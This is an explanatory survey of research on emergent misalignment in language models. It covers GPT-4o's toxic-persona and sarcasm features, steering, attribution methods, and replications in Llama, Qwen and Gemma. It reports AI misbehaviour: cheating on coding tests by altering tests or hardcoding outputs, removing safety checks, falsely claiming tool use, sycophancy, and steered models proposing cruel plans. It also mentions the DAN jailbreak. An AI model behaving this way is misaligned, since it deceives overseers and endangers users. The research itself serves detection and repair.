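The feature's activity within a passage is hard to interpret. It often peaks on words with no obvious connection to villainy, and it stays active over long stretches of text. It seems to track what kind of speaker is talking, which may not be clear from individual words.

The sarcasm features, #89, #31 and #55, behave similarly. In chat data, they were most active on instructions to play a sarcastic assistant and on the answers that followed. Their directions are related but distinct, with cosine similarities between 0.19 and 0.33. Sarcasm fits alongside malice here because a sarcastic speaker gives deliberately bad advice, like the advice in the training data. Obviously wrong answers tended to activate #31 and #55, while subtly wrong ones tended to activate the understatement feature.

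### Steering in both directions

The scores in the table come from adding a feature to a well-behaved model. Wang and colleagues also subtracted features from the misaligned copies, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and this reduced misalignment. Subtracting #10 almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code but left more of it in the copy trained on bad legal advice.

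The subtraction test is the fairer of the two because the researchers chose the ten features for their ability to make GPT-4o misaligned, not for their ability to repair a misaligned model. High scores at causing misalignment are therefore partly a result of that selection.

Even with the limit on incoherence, steering doesn't closely reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. OpenAI notes in its summary that answers steered strongly enough to be misaligned are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. It calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning makes.

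### Telling misaligned copies from aligned ones

For each fine-tuned copy, the researchers measured how much #10 had risen on the 44 prompts. The rise perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. A single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart, although prompts designed to elicit misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions.

The perfect separation is less impressive because the researchers had picked the feature by looking at nine of the misaligned copies. They did not use the copies trained on subtly wrong answers in that ranking, so those copies are a better test, but GPT-4o wrote the training data for both groups, covering the same eight areas.

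The researchers got a different result when they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on data written by people. They used answers to mathematics and general questions, and functions from real software, some with security holes. Some of these copies received moderate or high misalignment scores, but mainly when their answers were also incoherent. With a stricter limit on incoherence, the scores fell below 1%. One answer that the grader marked as misaligned advised urinating on one's own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. Feature #10 was hardly more active in these copies.

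The feature seems to have been more informative than the score in this case, since it distinguished garbled answers from malicious ones. But this also means that the clear separation applies to synthetic data written to be wrong, while a company is more likely to train by accident on ordinary human mistakes.

### Early warnings

Wang and colleagues next mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment first appeared when about 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was 0%.

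Such a reading could give a developer reason to re-examine a dataset that had passed behavioural tests. But each point in this experiment is a separate finished model, so the result doesn't show that #10 rises early in a single training run that later produces a misaligned model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) addresses that case by tracking changes in a model's traits from one training checkpoint to the next.

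It is also hard to say whether an alarm at 5% would be a false alarm. The copy had learned from some bad examples, which is worth knowing, but it never tested as misaligned.

A clearer case is a copy of GPT-4o the researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that passed automatic tests dishonestly, by skipping or altering the tests or writing in the expected outputs. This model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but #10 was more active in it than in a copy trained on honest solutions, and less active than in the broadly misaligned copies. Other tests did show that its behaviour had become worse.

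| Test | Trained on honest solutions | Trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have used tools it lacks | 6.6% | 17.8% |
| Removes safety checks when they get in the way | 22.9% | 45.7% |
| Invents facts about events after its training data | 4.3% | 8.3% |

So a feature found through one kind of misbehaviour gave a signal in a model that misbehaved in another way, but it did not fully explain the new behaviour. Adding #10 to GPT-4o raised the scores on the second and third tests but not the first. When the researchers repeated the model diffing on the cheating model, they found a feature for characters deceiving one another and another for descriptions of crimes. Each was among the features that most raised the score on one of the tests.

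The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code copy's score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Feature #10 fell in both cases, though with the health advice it did not return to its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* reports similarly rapid recovery, but warns that such swings may partly reflect surface properties of the training data, such as answer length.

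### How bad advice could bring in a character

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious or sarcastic. When the model is later trained on bad advice, strengthening a character who gives such advice makes the training answers more probable. It also makes the model more likely to show that character's other habits, such as recommending crime to someone who needs money.

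To test one link in this chain, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with #10, without fine-tuning it, and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on the incorrect sets therefore directly pushes the model toward activating the feature. Preventative steering at modest strengths relies on the same effect.

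The change in loss could also help a developer screen data before training on it. It predicted whether advice was incorrect with an area under the precision–recall curve (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when averaged over whole datasets.

An experiment with reinforcement learning provides weaker support. OpenAI trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is just a number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that training drew on a representation the model already had. Before this training, o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. Afterward, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. The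 autoencoder was built for GPT-4o, so the researchers could not check whether anything like #10 had become more active in o3-mini.

Fine-tuning that makes the assistant nastier may also make the model worse at playing other people. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on GPT-4o and three other models. They had each model play 100 characters and, as each character, rate 30 items about moral values from 0 to 5, ten times per item. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned models were also less consistent when they rated the same item again as the same character.

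Costa and Vicente conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent different characters, and that it may also shift the assistant towards a bad character. Some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general, because GPT-4o trained on secure code also chose the extremes 48% of the time. Insecure code had an extra effect in all four models, none of which lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

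### What a single feature leaves out

Steering a model with the toxic persona feature produces about as much misalignment as fine-tuning it on bad health advice, but the two resulting models misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues compared them on a wider set of 179 prompts that covers specific kinds of misbehaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o steered with #10 | GPT-4o steered with #55 | Trained on obviously wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
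|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57% | 23% | 60% | 20% |
| Recommends illegal actions | 54% | 78% | 96% | 14% |
| Gives factually wrong answers | 0% | 18% | 84% | 12% |
| Invents facts | 16% | 71% | 100% | 68% |
| Harms vulnerable users | 34% | 69% | 88% | 22% |
| Gives satirical or absurd answers | 1% | 59% | 4% | 2% |

Steering with #10 makes GPT-4o answer like a villain but keep its facts right. The model trained on health advice, however, nearly always invents facts when given the chance. The sarcasm features reproduce this better, but #55 also makes more than half the answers absurd. None of the ten features matched the profile of any fine-tuned model.

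This doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, because fine-tuning raises several features at once, and a combination of them might produce a match that one feature alone does not. The researchers found some signs of this. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in #55 than copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and gave more absurd answers. That comparison used only one training run per dataset, and the researchers say their understanding of how features and behaviours relate is limited.

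The profiles also weaken any claim based only on the overall score. Domingues and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across a range of models and datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and that a model with a low rate could still have changed greatly in one behaviour.

### Starting from a known fault

The search was easier than a real audit would be, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew the fine-tuned copies were misaligned, and they had prompts that elicited the misalignment and a grader that detected it. The training was brief and narrow, so the features they wanted were likely to be among those that changed most. After months of varied training, thousands of harmless features might have changed more.

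OpenAI also tested how well the method worked without the 44 prompts. The researchers ranked features by how much their activation rose on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, which any developer fine-tuning a model would have.

| Feature | Rank using only training data | Rank using the 44 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm and satire | 45 | 31 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 47 | 55 |
| Toxic persona | 58 | 10 |
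| Sarcastic advice | 73 | 89 |
| Scathing review | 316 | 269 |
| Understatement | 322 | 249 |
| "What not to do" | 795 | 340 |
| Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 | 274 |

An auditor who read through the top 100 features would have seen the four strongest, but would then have had to recognise a feature for villains' speech as the important one among many about format or topic. Auditors would normally use steering next to find out which features matter, but steering requires prompts and a grader for the misbehaviour, which nobody would have noticed yet. Wang and colleagues did not test how well steering works without such prompts and a grader.

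### Features that fell

The features at the other end of the ranking became less active after training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues described an initial analysis of them in an August 2025 addition to their paper. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published that December, gives a fuller account. It examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most and numbers them from the bottom of the ranking, so #−1 fell the most.

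The test for these features was whether restoring one would repair a misaligned copy of the model. Many of the ten that worked best concern answers and advice. They respond to the start of an answer on question-and-answer pages, to planning advice, or to supportive comments from people who have had the same problem. A few are harder to explain, such as one that responds to obituaries and other sad news.

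Adding feature #−1 to the misaligned copies brought misalignment below 1% in every copy, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the text less coherent.

The feature that OpenAI named "assistant persona" is most active on web pages that explain how to do something, in a tone that OpenAI compares to ChatGPT's. In conversations, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other feature is as active. Adding it made answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it made them more whimsical and abstract.

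Its role is similar to that of the Assistant Axis. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-weight models, in which sarcasm features rose and assistant-identity features fell.

Removing the protective features from the original GPT-4o had much less effect than restoring them in the misaligned copies. For many of the features that best restored alignment, removal produced little misalignment. The toxic persona and sarcasm features, however, caused misalignment when added to the original and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned copies. OpenAI infers that the features that became more active in the misaligned copies cause misalignment, while those that became less active protect against it. This makes sense if weakening the assistant character doesn't determine which character replaces it, since the replacement could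 be a harmless one, such as a whimsical storyteller, rather than a villain.

These results don't show that restoring #−1 generally works better than suppressing #10. According to the August version of the analysis, the researchers selected #−1's group of features for repairing misaligned models and #10's group for damaging a good one, so #−1's group has an advantage at repair. The score measures malice rather than accuracy, so a copy that scores below 1% could still give wrong advice about nosebleeds.

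OpenAI suggests that learning any new character may involve suppressing the default one. So far it has tested this only with misaligned characters.

### Attribution within a single model

Model diffing requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared. It also considers only the features that changed most, so a feature that causes misbehaviour but rose only slightly is never tested by steering. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to choose candidate features using only one model.

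They start with a prompt that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well, and keep one answer of each kind. For every feature, they estimate how much less likely the bad answer would become if the feature were held at its usual level while the model read the prompt. Testing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. They use a linear approximation instead:

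attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g shows how the loss on the answer responds to small changes in a. One gradient calculation is enough for all the features, because each feature then needs only two vector multiplications.

Suppose a feature's level at some token is 5 and its usual level is 2, so the second factor is 3. If raising the level by 1 would lower the loss on the bad answer by 0.2, then g · d is −0.2 and the attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Returning the feature to its usual level should raise the loss on that answer by about 0.6, making the answer less likely. If g · d for the good answer is 0.1, its attribution is −0.3. The difference, 0.9, indicates how much the feature raised the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good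 one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over tokens and many pairs of answers.

A feature scores highly only if both factors are large. A feature that could have produced the bad answer but was at its usual level scores zero. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the two levels, so the researchers still used steering to check the 100 highest-scoring features.

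OpenAI tested the attribution method on a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. More of the top 100 features by attribution could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, tested with 148 pairs, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

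The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political writing, and words close to its direction include "outrage" and "unacceptable". Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable endorsement of users' beliefs by 40 points. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and describe the overlap as surprising. Wang and colleagues' strongest feature was tied to villains' speech, so which feature ranks first probably depends on the model and on how researchers choose the candidates.

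Researchers can choose features by attribution without a second model, although they still used a separate aligned model to test whether a feature could cause the behaviour. Someone must first notice the misbehaviour and separate examples of it from acceptable answers, so a developer could use attribution to investigate a complaint about a deployed model, but not to find a fault that nobody had seen.

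## Finding similar persona features in open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot check GPT-4o's persona features directly, but they can look for similar ones in open-weight models. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors, began looking in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in May 2025. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study, but published their early results and the autoencoders they had trained. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has hosted the autoencoders since September 2025 under the title *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*.

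### Early results in Llama and Qwen

Each autoencoder had 131,072 features and was trained on 500 million activations, a small fraction of what OpenAI used. About 70% of the text came from ordinary pretraining sources and 30% from chats. In a side test on Llama, autoencoders trained on pretraining text yielded far fewer features related to misalignment than autoencoders trained on chats.

Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, then ran the original and the fine-tuned version on the same medical questions. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted:

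δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

δ is a difference in means between two models instead of two sets of answers. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between δ and every feature's direction, and kept the 200 most similar features. OpenAI had instead ranked features by how much their values rose. The two rankings can differ, because a feature's direction may resemble δ even if the feature is rarely active on those questions.

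They then steered with each feature while the model answered 32 two-option questions, and measured how much the probability of the misaligned option changed. This test is quick, but a feature that just makes the model more likely to answer "A" would also score well. The largest effects came from around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. The researchers used these scores and Claude's descriptions of the features to pick ten per model, at layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen.

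One of Llama's ten features responds to versions of the DAN jailbreak that ask for an evil character. When the researchers steered with it and asked for guests for a historical dinner party, Llama suggested Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. Another feature responds to psychological manipulation, and steering with it made Llama write about plans to isolate anyone who disobeyed its rule. A third responds to requests for nonsense. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model steered with this feature recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice cream parlour. Qwen's ten features included ones for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron.

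Setting the ten features to zero at their one layer considerably reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models and left coherence intact. Some misaligned answers remained, so the ten features don't account for the whole effect. Removing ten other features would have shown how much of the drop depended on these ten in particular.

Many of these features also became more active when the researchers fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, which complicates the idea that bad advice brings in a bad character. The increase was smaller than after bad advice, but it still surprised them. They tentatively suggest that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features, so any further training lets them recover a little. Narrow training might also make a model slightly worse at everything, including behaving like an assistant. Chance differences between training runs are a less likely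 cause, since a quick repeat with three random seeds per model gave fairly stable sets of features.

An auditor who sees a villain feature rise can't conclude that the training data was bad without also knowing how much the feature rises after harmless training on the same subject.

### Four models and three kinds of bad advice

Clemens Vetter, David Kaczér, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai built that comparison into a larger study in August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned two copies of each model in each of three areas: medicine, law and security. One copy learned from subtly harmful answers and the other from sound answers in the same area. The shift they measured for each feature was

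shift = average value after harmful answers − average value after sound answers

Suppose a feature averages 2 in the original model, 4 after training on sound medical advice and 5 after training on harmful medical advice. Training on harmful advice raised it by 3 and training on sound advice raised it by 2, so the shift due to the advice being harmful is 1.

The study used Arditi and Chen's autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Google DeepMind's released autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Training on harmful advice caused emergent misalignment in every model and every area of advice, at rates from 16.67% to 35.00%. After training on sound advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42% (one answer in 240). Each rate comes from one training run and 30 answers to each of eight questions, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

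Most of the 200 features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to character and tracked things like formatting, particular tokens or prompt structure. Vetter and colleagues read the feature descriptions and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as features for jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. They added each one to copies of the model trained on sound advice, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

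| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Leading feature | Misalignment when steered | Misalignment after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 25.42–35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.88% | 16.67–27.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 22.92–27.08% |
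| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 20.74–26.67% |

In total, 25 of the 126 features worked, or about 20%. The threshold for counting a feature as working was low, since one of Gemma 3's nine working features reached only 4.38%. The 62.08% result is exceptional even within Gemma 3, where the next best feature reached 12.50%.

That feature is most active on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, so it closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. When researchers steered Gemma 3 with it, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Other features produced different characters. In response to one prompt, Gemma 2 demanded that the whole world worship it, lectured about gender roles or called for mass action, depending on which of its three strongest features the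 researchers added.

Arditi and Chen had also reported three of the four features that worked in Llama and one of the five that worked in Qwen. Some overlap was likely, because both groups used the same autoencoders and looked for descriptions of villains, jailbreaks and sarcasm. The overlap still shows that the same features can be found with different training data and a different ranking method.

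### Random features as a baseline

To check whether steering caused misalignment just by disrupting the models, Vetter and colleagues steered Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen with 50 features per model, drawn at random from the 200 that had shifted most. For each feature, they recorded the highest misalignment rate reached while incoherent answers stayed within the limit. These rates averaged 0.06% in Llama, 0.06% in Gemma 2 and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 2.22%, 4.63% and 3.28% for the features chosen by description.

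The chosen features had a small advantage because the researchers tried extra strengths on the promising ones, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size. General disruption is therefore a poor explanation, and it clearly helps to read the descriptions when looking for features that matter. The random features had also risen during harmful training, so this baseline does not test whether rising matters. The researchers also did not run the baseline on Gemma 3, the model with the 62.08% result.

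### Features that rise, cause or cure

How far a steered feature shifted did not predict its effect. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in all three areas but caused only 10.42% misalignment. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona ranked between 87th and 120th. Qwen's strongest feature ranked 107th after legal advice and 1,430th after security advice. An auditor who looked at only the top 50 features would have missed the most powerful one in the study. But nearly all the steered features had ranked in the top 200 in at least one area, so features that barely shifted might still be less effective as a group.

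The researchers also subtracted features from the misaligned copies. How strongly a feature caused misalignment was only loosely related to how well subtracting it reversed misalignment, as four features from the Gemma models illustrate.

| Feature | Misalignment caused | Medical copy, before and after | Legal copy | Security copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 35.00% → 5.42% | 25.42% → 16.25% | 27.08% → 6.25% |
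| Gemma 3, AI and space colonisation | 4.38% | 35.00% → 4.17% | 25.42% → 8.75% | 27.08% → 7.08% |
| Gemma 2, prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 27.50% → 11.67% | 16.67% → 14.58% | 18.75% → 9.58% |
| Gemma 2, megalomaniacal declarations | 35.88% | 27.50% → 0.42% | 16.67% → 0.42% | 18.75% → 0.83% |

The science-fiction feature was the weakest of Gemma 3's nine at causing misalignment, but subtracting it reduced misalignment in two of the three misaligned copies more than subtracting the jailbreak persona did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches the cause of that copy's misalignment. A model can presumably become misaligned in several ways, and a feature may be able to cause one of them without contributing to the others.

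Strengthening features whose activation had fallen also reduced misalignment. Adding one for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment in Llama's medical copy from 22.92% to 1.67%, much as OpenAI's assistant features had done in GPT-4o. Random features were tested only for causing misalignment, not for reducing it, so it is hard to say how many of these reductions came from the particular feature and how many would have followed from any disturbance to the model. OpenAI quickly reversed misalignment with about 120 good examples, which suggests that it is easy to disrupt.

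### Tracing the features to web pages

The autoencoders had features for villains and jailbreaks before the harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the models learned about such characters in pretraining. To find out what kind of text the models might have learned from, Vetter and colleagues took one million web pages from an open corpus, divided equally among 24 topics. They used this corpus as a stand-in because the developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average value over all the tokens on a page. A page therefore ranks higher if the feature is active throughout than if it is active on only a single striking word.

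Many of the top pages described dark fictional characters. Others were about domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject. The pages came mostly from fan sites and blogs with political or moral opinions. A filter for harmful text would miss much of this material, since a survivor's account of abuse or an ironic political column is not harmful in itself.

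A page that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. Testing whether it did would require adding such pages to a model's pretraining data or removing them, and the researchers did not have enough compute for that. They did fine-tune models on each feature's top 1,000 pages, and the feature's activation increased in 21 of 23 cases.

### Why the pages did not cause misalignment

If these pages strengthen the features and the features cause misalignment, training on the pages might cause it too. Vetter and colleagues tested this with three features. For each feature, they took the top 50,000 pages, filtered them for quality and for misaligned content, had a model write a question that each page could answer, and kept the best 1,000 pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but preserved the human author's content and tone. In the other, it wrote a new question and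 answer, using the page only as a starting point. The researchers also ran both versions on randomly chosen pages.

These are the results for the two Gemma models with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers, then the share of incoherent ones.

| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that activate the feature | 2.29%, 73.33% | 4.58%, 32.08% |
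| Synthetic pairs based on those pages | 6.25%, 16.25% | 10.42%, 9.58% |
| Human-written pages chosen at random | 3.75%, 66.25% | 1.67%, 37.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.75%, 9.17% | 3.96%, 8.75% |

Training on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. With fewer pages and a lower learning rate, the Gemma models stayed coherent, but less than 1% of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused misalignment without much incoherence, and they transferred between models. For example, 10.83% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned after it was trained at a middle learning rate on pairs based on Gemma 3's pages.

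Format is probably part of the reason, because a chat model learns to produce replies and a web page isn't one. After training on unedited pages, the models often produced text that looked like a web page instead of an answer. It may also matter whether a language model wrote the training text. These two factors can't be the full explanation, since the synthetic pairs based on random pages had the same format and were written by the same model but caused less misalignment.

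This comparison is fairly weak. Across four pairings of model and learning rate, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher with the feature's pages than with random pages, but only one pairing was statistically significant on its own, and each rests on a single trained model. The random pages also don't seem to have gone through the filter for misaligned content, so the filter may account for some of the effect attributed to the persona feature.

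OpenAI's human-written data included answers to questions, which already have the right format, but fine-tuning on it caused almost no coherent misalignment. This hints that the web pages lacked something besides the right format, although the answers in OpenAI's data were mistaken rather than villainous. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, and that synthetic replies point to that character more efficiently. Fine-tuning on human-written replies with the same villainous content would be a good test of this, but nobody has done it yet.

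### Shared directions without an autoencoder

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of work, which is unnecessary if subtraction is enough. In Arditi and Chen's method, subtraction already gives the direction of change, and the autoencoder breaks that direction into parts a person can interpret. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found without an autoencoder that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data changes a model along similar directions.

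*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. An index of how much their activation changes shared one direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same kind. Random changes are a weak baseline, however, because Arditi and Chen's result for good advice suggests that three fine-tunes on sound advice might also share a direction. Comparing the bad-advice fine-tunes with these would show how much of the 0.90 is related to misalignment.

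The same study looked for the relevant directions before any harmful training. The original model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in activations had to come from how the system prompt described the speaker. This avoids a weakness of ordinary persona vectors, which are computed by comparing answers that differ in content as well as character.

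Repeating this over many descriptions and four subject areas gave a small group of directions that the areas largely shared. Adding them to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while at least 98% of answers were coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, and did so just as completely after the researcher had taken out the part they share with the Assistant Axis. This suggests that they don't work simply by weakening the assistant, even though their average cosine similarity with the axis is 0.565.

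An outside researcher can use a few prompts, and no autoencoder, to find directions that cause misalignment, at least in this one model. But the researcher must first think of the contrast between reckless and careful speakers, and would probably not have thought of a preacher of gender roles. The separate autoencoder features also let Vetter and colleagues find matching web pages. A single shared direction would hide the differences between features that appeared when they tried to remove the misalignment from the three copies.

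Fine-tuned models may share some internal components as well as a direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads, the units within an attention layer that carry information between tokens. In three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same places. On fixed responses, activations from those heads in one fine-tune could partly replace the corresponding activations in another.

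### The case for single neurons

A still simpler option is to use the model's own neurons, which are the intermediate numbers inside each MLP. Each neuron's value multiplies a fixed direction, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore steer the model with any neuron's direction without training anything. They turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

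Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. He estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent jumble to neurons whose meaning has branched out. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

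In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the figure is now about 70% in a random sample of 500. Better tools explain part of the increase, but a more generous standard may also contribute, since a neuron for both "iy" and "do it yourself" now counts as having a single function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this standard, according to an IBTimes UK article (2026) about the dispute. Nanda also doubts that explaining much of what a neuron does will lead to a complete understanding.

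Other work is consistent with Cammarata's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve many more parts than tracing it through features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

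Even if a model's neurons are readable, there may not be one for each trait. Cammarata expects a broad label such as "deception" to split into many finer parts, and a persona is broader still. Yet pushing a single neuron can change who a model claims to be. The *Neuron Persona Library* website records a model's replies to "Who are you?" as its makers pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Slightly more replies (35,074) were off topic. With so many neurons, a search will always turn up some striking replies, and one answer to one question is weak evidence of what a neuron does.

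Chawla and Dhiman (2026) ran a more careful test in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, aiming to make a fictional texting partner in Qwen3.5-4B warmer or more distant. They first tried four neurons that an online catalogue recommended for other characters and quirks, but none gave the intended style. One called "Partner" mostly made the model insert words like "partner".

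They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, and ranked the model's neurons by how much their activations differed between the two, weighted by how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream. The results depended heavily on the wording of the contrast. When they compared guarded replies with ordinary assistant replies, the search picked neurons that had little effect or produced help-desk prose, but when both replies were in the character's voice, it picked neuron 7515 in layer 9.

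Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale of 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering, 1.17 to 2.00 when steering with random neurons from the same layer, and 2.58 to 2.96 when steering with the chosen neuron at the same strength. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged the chosen neuron's replies more distant whenever they noticed a difference, but many pairs seemed about the same.

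Steering the neuron also affected more than warmth. At that strength, the character correctly answered what 9 times 6 is in one of three trials, and otherwise avoided the question with replies such as "Who cares about math". Without steering, it was right all three times. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare the neuron with an ordinary persona vector or with an instruction to act distant, so it is unclear whether steering a single neuron works better than those simpler methods.

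## Three attempts to steer sycophancy

Researchers steered sycophancy before anyone had published a persona vector. One group built a vector from paired answers, another reused vectors made for unrelated characters, and a third looked for a direction that indicates when a model is about to give in to a user. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the groups used "sycophancy" to mean different behaviours.

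### Paired answers on Llama 2

In December 2023 Panickssery and colleagues built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They called their method contrastive activation addition, or CAA. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky et al.)

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two options. In the sycophancy questions, users describe themselves and ask which option the model agrees with, and one option matches the user's likely views. For example, Harjit, a committed Sikh, asks whether living by Sikh scripture is essential for spiritual fulfilment or only one path among several. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic option and once with the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted the second activation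 from the first, and averaged the differences over 1,000 questions. The two runs differ only in the final letter, but the effect of the letter itself averages out only if the sycophantic option is A about as often as B.

The activation at a single letter may carry information about character. When the researchers let the model continue past the letter, it justified the answer. Given the letter for Harjit's own view, it even wrote as though it were a Sikh.

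They steered the model by adding the vector at a middle layer, at every token after the user's prompt. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model with the vector added at strength 2 called this a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it warned about sugar and fat. The average effects, at strength 1, were less dramatic.

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
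|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, probability of the sycophantic option | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 13B model, probability of the sycophantic option | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 7B model, free answers scored from 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy on all three tests. Adding it increased sycophancy in free answers but slightly reduced it on multiple-choice questions, even though the vector came from questions of that kind. Of the seven behaviours tested in the 13-billion-parameter model, this happened only with sycophancy. Even with the vector added, free answers scored only 1.26 out of 10 for sycophancy, so the dessert reply is not typical.

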